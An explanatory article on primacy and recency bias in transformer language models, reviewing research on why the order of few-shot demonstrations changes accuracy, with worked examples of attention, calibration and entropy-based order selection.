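# Primacy bias in transformers and memory-based explanations of why the order of in-context examples matters

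## Attention, in-context examples, and what primacy and recency mean

A language model can often do a task it wasn't specifically trained for if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each example, an input together with its answer, a demonstration. The model's answers depend on which demonstrations the prompt contains and on their order, even where a person would see no reason for the order to matter. Order sensitivity is how much the model's accuracy or predictions change when the same demonstrations appear in a different order. One family of explanations, based on memory, holds that the model's attention mechanism gives some positions in the prompt more influence than others, usually the earliest (primacy bias) or the latest (recency bias).

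Here is a prompt with four demonstrations of a sentiment task:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.               Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot drags from the first scene. Sentiment: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again.      Sentiment: positive
Review: Wooden acting and a dull script.     Sentiment: negative
Review: Lovely songs, but the story drags.   Sentiment:
```

The last line is the query, the new input that the model must answer. The model continues the text, and the word it puts after the final colon is its answer. The prompt contains no instruction to judge films or to answer with one of two words, so the model has to infer both from the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method on a large scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They typically supplied between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted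 into a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration added and 71.2% with several.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stayed fixed throughout. Whatever a model picks up from demonstrations in a prompt exists only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that prompt.

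Four in-context examples have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Most people who write a prompt pick an order without thinking about it.

### How attention combines earlier tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query vector (no relation to the query at the end of the prompt), a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key of each token it may attend to, and divides by the square root of the key's length. That gives one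 score *s* per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

A toy version of the film prompt shows how position can affect the answer. Suppose the final token attends only to the four labels, "positive" has the value +1 and "negative" the value −1, and a weighted average above zero produces the answer "positive". Suppose also that the second demonstration's label has a score of 1, because the demonstration shares the word "drags" with the query, and the other labels have scores of 0. The second label then gets a weight of 0.475 and the others 0.175 each, so the average is −0.30 and the answer is "negative". Shuffling the demonstrations changes nothing, because each label keeps the same score wherever its demonstration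 appears.

Suppose the first demonstration, whichever it is, gets 2 added to its score. When "A warm and funny film" comes first, its label takes 0.61 of the weight, the average rises to +0.39, and the answer becomes "positive". When "The plot drags" comes first, its label takes 0.87 of the weight, the average falls to −0.83, and the answer is "negative". Only the order of the demonstrations differs between the two cases. This is a simple example of primacy bias, and adding the bonus to the last demonstration instead would create a recency bias. A real model has no line of code that adds 2 to the first score, so a memory-based explanation has to find something in the architecture or the training that has a similar effect.

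Real models are also much bigger than the toy. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and represents each token with 12,288 numbers. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head learns its own way of producing queries, keys and values. Some heads have recognisable functions. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

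Another three parts of the design affect how order matters. One is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Even before training, the vectors for the fourth review in the film prompt can therefore contain information about the first three, but the vectors for the first review can't contain information about anything after it.

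Each layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around each of these two steps, which adds the step's input to its output to give x + Sublayer(x). They then rescale the result. A token's own vector therefore has a direct path through the layers, and each layer adds a change to it.

Position encodings give a transformer information about each token's position. The original 2017 design adds a pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors before the first layer. Two later schemes act on the attention scores instead. RoPE rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between tokens, and ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to that distance, which biases attention toward nearby text.

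A transformer with a causal mask and more than one layer can be sensitive to the order of its input even without position encodings. In the first layer, the final token computes an average that does not depend on the order of the tokens. In the second layer, the vectors it averages already depend on which tokens came before each of them, so the result depends on order. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) infers that any primacy in language models must come from their training data or from the task, because a transformer without position encodings is insensitive to input order, but this does not follow for models with a causal mask.

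### Primacy and recency, from word lists to long prompts

The words "primacy" and "recency" come from the psychology of memory. In a free-recall experiment, people see or hear a list of words and then repeat as many as they can in any order. They recall words from the start of the list (the primacy effect) and the end (the recency effect) better than those in between, so a plot of recall against list position is U-shaped. *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on a smartphone app for such experiments, summarises these standard findings. In *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)*, participants recalled 71.3% of early words, 53.5% of middle words and 73.1% of late ones.

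A common explanation of the primacy effect is that people silently repeat, or rehearse, the first words while the later ones arrive. The usual explanation of the recency effect is that the last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins, and a distracting task of 15 to 30 seconds before recall can remove the effect. A standard transformer has no obvious counterpart to either mechanism, because it does not rehearse and every token in its attention window remains available.

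It was therefore somewhat surprising that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, found a similar curve in language models. They took 2,655 real search queries and, for each, built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They then varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, the percentage of correct answers was as follows:

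| Place of the passage with the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% with no passages, which is higher than its score with the answer in tenth place. The U-shaped curve for which people often cite the paper varies a good deal between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained far more when the answer came first than when it came last. LongChat showed primacy and hardly any recency, MPT favored recency, and Claude-1.3 had a shallow curve with almost equal ends. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 showed only recency, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed both effects. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed primacy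 because their models were too small.

These are old models, but the weakness in the middle persists in newer ones, though it depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt, with 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, three of four flagship models current in May 2026 scored at most 4 points lower in the middle of a 64,000-token prompt than at the end. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the prompt length. The experiment did not test primacy, because no condition put the problem at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in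 Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the preference shifts with prompt length and task.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences and found that, beyond the bottom two layers, every head concentrated on the first token, whatever that token was. They called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. They argued that the excess weight goes to the first tokens because the causal mask lets every later token attend to them.

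They tested whether the content of those tokens mattered. When Llama-2-13B processed a book with access to only the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. With access to the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60.

The line-break test is a reason for caution about treating the attention sink as the cause of primacy bias, even though both involve the start of the text. A model can attend heavily to the first token while making almost no use of its meaning. If that token's value vector were zero, even a large attention weight on it would add nothing to the output. In the film prompt, the sink would most likely fall on the first "Review" or on a start-of-text marker before it. We would still need to explain why that should help the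 label "positive" at the end of the line.

### Which order, and which memory

Researchers test the effects of "order" in at least three ways. Some shuffle the demonstrations within their block. *PEARL* (2025), a method for training models to withstand such shuffles, goes through all six arrangements of three demonstrations. Others keep the demonstrations in the same sequence and move the whole block, for instance from before the instructions to after the query. Liu and colleagues moved a single relevant passage to different positions in a long text that contained nothing else useful.

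A result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. The 20-passage prompts averaged nearly 3,000 tokens and had only one relevant passage, while the film prompt has fewer than 100 tokens and all four of its demonstrations are relevant. Shuffling demonstrations also changes what comes before each one and therefore, because of the causal mask, what information its vectors can contain. Moving the whole block keeps the demonstrations in the same order but changes their position relative to the instructions and the query. A prompt writer who puts the best demonstration first because of the U-shaped curve is assuming that the result holds despite all these differences.

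"Memory" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the weights, which store what the model learned in training. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions without any passages, it used what Liu and colleagues call parametric memory. Theorists sometimes describe a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors so that presenting one vector returns the other. The demonstrations in a prompt don't change the weights, so a theory of this kind can explain order sensitivity only by showing how fixed weights process the same demonstrations in different orders.

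Memory can also mean the activations that a model keeps while it processes the prompt. The model computes a key and a value for each token in every layer, and software caches them so that attention can use them when the model processes later tokens. Xiao and colleagues edited this cache when they removed and restored the first four tokens. The cache holds the demonstrations and lasts as long as the prompt does.

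The remaining sense comes from psychologists' recall tests. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained models on lists of 64 nouns and scored them as psychologists score people. For each position in the list, they computed the share of trials in which the model recalled the item at that position. These shares form a serial position curve. Memory here refers to behaviour. A curve that is high at the start shows that the model often recalled the early items, but many different mechanisms could produce it.

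"Primacy bias" can also refer to an effect of training order rather than of position within a prompt. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term for the way data seen early in training can impair what a model learns later.

### What an ideal learner would do with the order

To call order sensitivity a fault, one needs some idea of how a model ought to respond to order. Suppose that someone draws the demonstrations independently from a single task, and write *f* for the task, the rule that links inputs to answers. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior probability p(f) for each candidate rule and multiplies it by the probability that the rule gives to each observed answer:

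p(f | examples) ∝ p(f) × p(y₁ | x₁, f) × p(y₂ | x₂, f) × … × p(yₖ | xₖ, f)

Changing the order of the factors doesn't change a product, so the learner's beliefs about *f* depend on which examples it has seen, not on their order. The same is true of its prediction for the query, which averages over those beliefs. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) sets this out for regression tasks, where the Bayesian average is also the predictor with the lowest expected squared error. In a simpler case, the task is to predict the next label from the counts of earlier labels, with the standard prior that Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) use in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. After three positives and one negative, the probability of another positive is (3 + ½) / (4 + 1) = 0.7, wherever the negative appeared.

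This argument depends on the assumption that the examples are independent. If the reviews came from one critic, in date order, and the critic had grown harsher over the years, the later ones would be better evidence about the next verdict, and a recency effect would be correct. Wakayama and Suzuki acknowledge that the best predictor can depend on order when examples depend on one another. Chlon and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary from meaningful order, and as a control they use prompts in which the first demonstration does have a special role. The four reviews in the film prompt are unrelated and their order is arbitrary, as it is in most classification prompts.

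*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses this baseline as a test, and argues that a predictor that makes efficient use of arbitrarily ordered examples should at least roughly recognise that their order is arbitrary. Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail the exact version of the test, and examine how much the failure adds to a model's loss. They prove that the average loss over the possible orders equals the loss from averaging the model's predictions across those orders, plus an extra term that is never negative. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 under one order and 0.5 under another, its average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.58 bits. Averaging the two predictions first gives a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.51 bits. The difference, about 0.06 bits, is the average extra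 loss from using a single arbitrary order.

An ordinary transformer is not guaranteed to meet the baseline. Wakayama and Suzuki study a model that meets it by construction, because its attention is uniform and averages the examples. A language model with a causal mask would have to learn to cancel the effects of order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) considers one natural method, which is to sort the examples into a standard order first so that their original order is irrelevant. The mask prevents this because sorting requires information from later tokens to reach earlier ones. In the paper's experiments, models with the mask did no better than chance at undoing a shuffle, and removing the mask brought them close to perfect accuracy.

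## Reordering the same few examples: how far accuracy moves

An ideal learner would give the same answer to the film prompt's query under all 24 orders of its demonstrations. In 2021, two groups tried every order on real models and found that accuracy could drop from about 90% to chance (50%).

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, drew four examples at random, two positive and two negative, from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They made a prompt from each of the 24 possible orders and tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and on GPT-3 models from 2.7 to 175 billion. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, while others stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. With a good order, the largest GPT-2 passed 90%, comparable to supervised models trained on more than 60,000 examples.

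They then repeated the test with more sets of demonstrations and on eleven classification datasets, using 256 test items from each. These are the SST-2 results, in percent:

| Model | Mean over all orders | Standard deviation | Mean of the four best orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 | 7.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 | 13.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 | 10.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 | 10.8 | 86.1 |
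| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 | 10.7 | 89.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 | 0.6 | 94.7 |

Order seems to barely affect the 175-billion-parameter model on SST-2, but only because the task had become easy for it. On Subj, where the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3, and its four best orders averaged 81.1%. Adding demonstrations did not reliably narrow the spread either, although *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that with newer models the spread stays small on classification tasks and grows on reasoning tasks.

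### Good orders in one model, bad in another

An order that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so a prompt writer can't count on finding a good order once and reusing it. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy in each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7B and 175B GPT-3 models was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5B GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8B version.

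Lu and colleagues also looked at the labels alone. Two positives (P) and two negatives (N) can form six patterns, each covering four of the 24 orders: NNPP, NPNP, NPPN, PNNP, PNPN and PPNN. The ranking of the patterns also looked random from one model to the next, and they concluded that no label pattern is good across models.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A standard deviation of 0.6 points on 256 reviews is about one and a half reviews, so the 175B model's ranking of SST-2 orders may depend on one or two borderline cases. A ranking that noisy would correlate poorly with any other. The disagreement between GPT-2 sizes is more convincing because order moved their accuracy by ten points or more, though the order that fell to 51.6% is a single striking case. The pattern test has the further problem of ranking only six items. At that size, correlations between unrelated rankings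 have a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and only a correlation of about 0.89 would pass the usual 5% significance test. The models could have shared a moderate preference for some patterns without this test detecting it.

### Skewed answers and the pull of the last label

Lu and colleagues found that in most of the bad orders, the model gave one of the two labels far too often. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already offered an explanation for this in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested ten sets of four SST-2 demonstrations in every order on the 2.7B GPT-3, and accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% as the order changed. Even with only two demonstrations, a prompt with a negative review followed by a positive one scored 88.5%, while the same reviews in reverse scored 51.3%.

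To find out why, they counted how often the model answered "positive" on a balanced test set under different label patterns. The model favoured whichever label was more frequent in the prompt, which they called majority label bias. It also favoured labels near the end, which is recency bias. After two positives and two negatives, it strongly preferred "negative". After three positives and one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", so the last label outweighed the three before it.

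The model also favored later answers in a task without fixed labels. In LAMA, a test of factual recall, the model completes sentences such as "Khalid Karami was born in" after seeing four completed examples. Sometimes the right answer matches one of the four, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the rate at which repetition would have been correct. The model repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often, the second's 8.3, the third's 14.3 and the fourth's 16.1. It showed recency bias but almost no primacy bias, since it favored the first answer barely more than the second.

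Attention could plausibly explain the majority bias. In the toy model of the film prompt, the final token attends to every label token, so a label that occurs three times gets three shares of the attention. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested this by removing one demonstration with the label "foo", and found that total attention to the "foo" labels fell.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models prefer words that were common in their training text, a bias unrelated to the demonstrations. On DBPedia, a topic-classification dataset with 14 equally frequent classes, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

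These biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in one direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews, including many negative ones, a high probability of being positive. Raising the cut-off for calling a review positive from 50% to 68% would have produced 94% accuracy, so the model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones under that prompt.

### Calibration, with an example

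Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to estimate the shift and divide it out. They put a query with no content, such as "N/A", after the demonstrations. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive) as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The method, which they call contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the empty one, and picks the label with the larger result:

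score(label) = p(label | query) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a real review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", so its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Calibration changes the answer to "negative", because "positive" now scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and "negative" scores 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10. With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The correction needs no labelled data, but it has to be recalculated whenever the demonstrations, their order or the format change.

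With four demonstrations, calibration raised the 2.7B GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On the news-topic dataset AG News, it raised the 175B model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. That standard deviation is across different sets of demonstrations, so it does not isolate the effect of order. Lu and colleagues isolated that effect by calibrating the 1.5B GPT-2 under every order of two-demonstration prompts. Accuracy rose substantially, but the spread between orders remained high.

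If order affected only the cut-off, a perfect correction for each order would have removed most of that spread. So either the order also changes how well the model separates positive from negative reviews, or "N/A" measures the shift imperfectly. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' one-demonstration SST-2 test, calibrated accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 79.4% depending on the empty query. "The" gave the lowest figure and "the man." the highest, though neither expresses an opinion about a film.

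### Choosing an order by entropy

Lu and colleagues responded to the skewed answers in a different way. They left the model's outputs alone and looked for orders that produced balanced answers. Trying each order on labelled examples would work, but someone with only four labelled examples has none to spare. Their method therefore gets its test inputs from the model itself:

1. Under each of the 24 orders, the model continues the prompt and so writes new reviews in the same format.
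2. The method pools these reviews and discards their labels, which may be wrong. The result is an unlabelled probing set.
3. Under each order, the model classifies every review in the probing set.
4. The method scores each order by the entropy of the predicted labels and keeps the four highest-scoring orders.

They called this score GlobalE, for global entropy:

GlobalE = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the fraction of the probing set to which the model gives label *v*. An order that leads the model to call 95 of 100 reviews positive scores 0.29 bits, and an order with a 55–45 split scores 0.99 bits. A second score, LocalE, computes the entropy of the model's label probabilities for each review and averages the results. It penalises orders that make the model overconfident about everything.

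GlobalE raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across the eleven datasets, and LocalE by 9.6%. A relative gain of 13% would take an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. For the 1.5B GPT-2 on SST-2, GlobalE raised the mean from 66.8% to 81.8%, not far below the 86.1% of the four best orders. Using two of the four demonstrations as a small validation set raised it only to 71.4%. GlobalE made no difference for the 175B GPT-3 on SST-2, where accuracy hardly varied with order.

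The score measures how balanced the model's predictions are, not how accurate, so a model that answered at random would get nearly the maximum. The method works because bad orders usually produce unbalanced predictions, but it is less justified when the true labels are also unbalanced. On TREC, a question-classification dataset with uneven classes, GlobalE reduced the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%, although it helped the larger models slightly.

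The gain has also shrunk. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared ordering methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over five classification datasets. With four demonstrations, GlobalE left average accuracy at 71.2% on Qwen and raised it from 70.7% to 71.7% on Llama. This may not be a fair replication, because they describe GlobalE as favouring orders that make the model consistently confident, which is not how Lu and colleagues defined it. But there was less to gain in any case, since choosing the best of many random orders with labelled validation data raised accuracy only to 73.6% on Qwen and 73.3% on Llama.

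### Reordering compared with replacing the examples

Most work on in-context learning has focused on which demonstrations to use and treated their order as secondary. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared the effects of selection and order. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The tasks included classifying news articles, answering multiple-choice exam questions and solving maths problems, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt.

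For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets under one order, averaged over the orders. On average, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25, so replacing the demonstrations moved accuracy only about 14% more than reordering them.

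Selection sensitivity was 9% higher than order sensitivity on classification and 46% higher on tasks where the model writes out a solution. The ratio of selection to order sensitivity also varied between models, from 0.85 for GPT-5 Nano, where order mattered more, to 1.67 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. These averages cover very uneven results across datasets. For example, reordering changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 8.8 points on DBPedia and by 1.0 on AG News.

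The comparison is less clean than it appears, because the two measures overlap. To apply "the same order" to different sets, Li and colleagues sorted each set alphabetically, within labels for the classification tasks, and then applied the same permutation. Different demonstrations in the same permutation still make a new arrangement. Suppose each accuracy in the grid is an overall average plus an effect of the set, an effect of the permutation, and an effect of how well those particular demonstrations suit those particular places. Then, roughly:

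- order variance = permutation effect² + fit effect²
- selection variance = set effect² + fit effect²

The near-equality of the two measures shows that comparing two sets of demonstrations, each tried in a single order, is unreliable, because reshuffling the examples could produce a difference of the same size. It doesn't show that choosing good examples matters about as much as ordering them well, because a large fit effect would make the two measures similar whatever the other effects are.

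Li and colleagues also tested how well labelled data can identify good orders. They scored 128 random orders on a development set of 1,000 labelled examples and tested the best-scoring one on the 500 test questions. On classification tasks, searching 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set. Tasks with written solutions needed 64 to 100 orders to pass 95%. About 250 development examples worked as well as 1,000.

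Those percentages make the method look better than it sometimes was. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.8% over all orders, and scored 66.9% with the chosen order and 69.6% with the best one. The average was already about 95% of the best score, and the search closed less than a third of the remaining gap. On DBPedia, the same model went from an average of 32.6% to 63.7% with the chosen order, against a best of 64.3%. A search helps a lot when accuracy depends heavily on order, but Llama on DBPedia was an extreme case. Gemma 7B's chosen order on DBPedia did slightly worse than its average order, at 83.8% against 84.7%.

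Good orders also failed to transfer between datasets. The best order for MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged 40.0% on GSM8K across nine models, the same as a random order. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that good orders are fragile. But these orders are permutations of an alphabetical list, so a good one might amount to "put the alphabetically third problem first", and the third problem in one dataset is unrelated to the third in another. No theory of primacy or recency predicts that such an order would transfer.

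Their paper also says that Zhao and colleagues attributed GPT-3's order sensitivity to its reliance on early examples, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased toward late ones.

For larger models the evidence is thinner. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) include a small test of demonstration order on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. Reordering the demonstrations changed the answer to at most 0.5% of 200 GSM8K maths problems, but it changed the result for 32% to 54% of HumanEval programming tasks. The researchers suggest that a maths problem has one right answer while a programming task has many acceptable ones, and that the order of the demonstrations can affect which one the model prefers. The HumanEval figure is therefore not an equivalent drop in accuracy. Some of the changes may not come from order, because the Gemini models sometimes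 gave different answers to an identical prompt in the study's tests on other tasks.

### Does the disagreement between models rule out a positional bias?

Lu and colleagues found that the same label patterns are not good for every model, which suggests an argument against memory-based explanations. If attention always favoured the last demonstration, or always the first, the same patterns should skew every model's answers, and so the same patterns should be good for every model. On this argument, order sensitivity can't come from a fixed preference for one end of the prompt.

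The argument assumes that models differ in nothing else that affects the balance of their answers. Suppose instead that each model also has a label bias *b*, a preference for "positive" or "negative" that does not depend on order. Write yᵢ = +1 if the demonstration in place *i* is positive and −1 if it is negative, and wᵢ for the weight of that place. The total push toward "positive" is

push = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + w₄y₄

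On a balanced test set, accuracy is highest when the push is close to zero. Now take three models with the same recency bias, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from first place to last, and different label biases:

| Pattern | Push with b = 0 | Push with b = +3 | Push with b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNPP | +4 | +7 | +1 |
| NPNP | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| NPPN | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| PNNP | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| PNPN | −2 | +1 | −5 |
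| PPNN | −4 | −1 | −7 |

The model with no label bias does best with NPPN and PNNP. The model that prefers "positive" does best with PNPN or PPNN, whose endings counteract its preference, and the model that prefers "negative" does best with NNPP or NPNP. The rank correlation is 0.06 between the first two models and −0.97 between the last two. A researcher comparing these rankings would see no common pattern, although all three models have exactly the same recency bias.

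A difference in the strength of the positional bias can have a similar effect. If the weights are three times as large and *b* stays at +3, PPNN has a push of −9 and goes from joint best to joint second worst.

Some evidence suggests that real models have such label biases. If *b* were 0, reversing a prompt of one positive and one negative demonstration would reverse the push without changing its size, so both orders should be about equally accurate. But Zhao and colleagues' pair scored 88.5% in one order and 51.3% in the other. A preference for "negative" would explain the gap, because a final positive review would cancel it and a final negative review would reinforce it. It is less obvious why the bias should differ between sizes of GPT-2, since OpenAI trained them on the same text and they should therefore have similar word preferences. A direct test would be to measure each size's answer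 to "N/A" under all 24 orders and see whether it predicts which orders fail.

The direction of the positional bias may also vary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced a pull toward late labels and an opposing mechanism inside Qwen3-4B. It found that the net effect of order changes sign between six and twelve demonstrations. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a finding that ChatGPT mostly favours labels listed earlier.

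Good orders do sometimes transfer between models when the items serve different functions. *PRISM* (2026) reordered six reasoning instructions, and the best orders for one model kept an advantage on three others, although the detailed ranking of orders varied. This may be because instructions, unlike four unrelated film reviews, have a natural sequence that any capable model can use.

The failure to transfer is therefore evidence against a universal recipe, such as always alternating the labels or always ending on a positive example, but not against a recency or primacy bias that all models share. The pattern test could not have distinguished between these two biases. Reversing the weights to 4, 3, 2 and 1 turns the recency bias into a primacy bias. With *b* = 0, this changes the sign of every push but not its size, so the six patterns keep the same ranking by accuracy. To find out which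 end of the prompt has more influence, researchers have to record which answers a model gives, as Zhao and colleagues did with LAMA, and not only how many are right.

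## Weights as an associative memory: what the 2023 paper shows about early positions

Lu and colleagues' results are compatible with a positional bias shared by many models, but they do not show what would cause it. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou found that demonstrations mostly worked best near the start of the prompt. To explain this, they cite *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) as "linking primacy bias to underlying transformer memory mechanisms".

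Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial copying task and explained the trained weights as associative memories. They do not discuss primacy bias, though one of their findings concerns early positions. That finding is about training, and what it implies for demonstrations depends on how the copying works.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

To see how a matrix can store pairs of vectors, take three countries and their capitals, and give each a vector:

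- France = (1, 0, 0), Japan = (0, 1, 0), Kenya = (0, 0, 1)
- Paris = (0, 1, 0), Tokyo = (0, 0, 1), Nairobi = (1, 0, 0)

The outer product of two vectors, written *vu*ᵀ, is a table. Its entry in row *r* and column *c* is the *r*-th number of *v* times the *c*-th number of *u*. The outer product of Paris and France therefore has a 1 in row 2, column 1, and zeros everywhere else. Adding the outer products of all three pairs gives one matrix:

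```
W = Paris·Franceᵀ + Tokyo·Japanᵀ + Nairobi·Kenyaᵀ

    0  0  1
  = 1  0  0
    0  1  0
```

Multiplying W by France gives (0, 1, 0), which is Paris. The result is the sum of the stored capitals, each weighted by the dot product of its country with the input. France has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with Japan and Kenya, so only Paris remains in the sum.

If Japan's vector were (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, its dot product with France's would be 0.6, and presenting France would return Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo. The memory therefore needs vectors that barely overlap, and random vectors with many entries have this property. With 128 entries, the size Bietti and colleagues mostly used, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.09 in magnitude, so one matrix can hold many pairs with little interference.

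Pairs can also have different strengths. The general form is

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ

and testing the matrix with uᵢ on one side and vⱼ on the other returns roughly αᵢⱼ, the strength of that pair. If the strength of Kenya and Nairobi were 0.1, presenting Kenya would still return Nairobi ahead of the other capitals, but only just. In an attention layer, softmax makes this difference matter a lot. Among ten candidates, one with a score of 5 against zeros takes 94% of the attention, and one with a score of 0.1 takes 11%, hardly more than an equal share.

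Associative memories are much older than transformers, and Bietti and colleagues compare their version to those that Willshaw and colleagues described in 1969 and Kohonen in 1972. They add an account of how training stores the pairs. If a matrix sits between fixed input and output vectors, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of outer products to it. Each pair's weight in this sum depends on how often the input occurs and on the gap between the true probability of the output and the probability the model currently gives it. Pairs that are common in the training data, and that the model still predicts poorly, get the largest additions.

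### A task with global and local pairs

The training sequences were strings of 256 characters from an alphabet of 65. Most characters followed the previous one as often as they do in a small collection of Shakespeare's text, where "u" nearly always follows "q". These global pairs are the same in every sequence, so a model can store them in its weights.

Each sequence also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same partner within that sequence. In one sequence "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t", while in the next "a" and "t" had other partners. When a trigger first appears, nothing earlier in the sequence shows what its partner will be. From the second appearance on, a model can predict the partner correctly every time by using the earlier occurrence, so Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy only from that point. In one version of the task the triggers were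 the same characters in every sequence, and in the other each sequence drew its own.

A standard two-layer transformer scored over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer scored about 55%.

### Three matrices that make an induction head

The two-layer model succeeds by forming an induction head, which has to find a "b" by the "a" that came before it. This is difficult with one layer because a "b" on its own carries no information about the preceding token. The first layer has to add that information so that the second can use it to find the "b".

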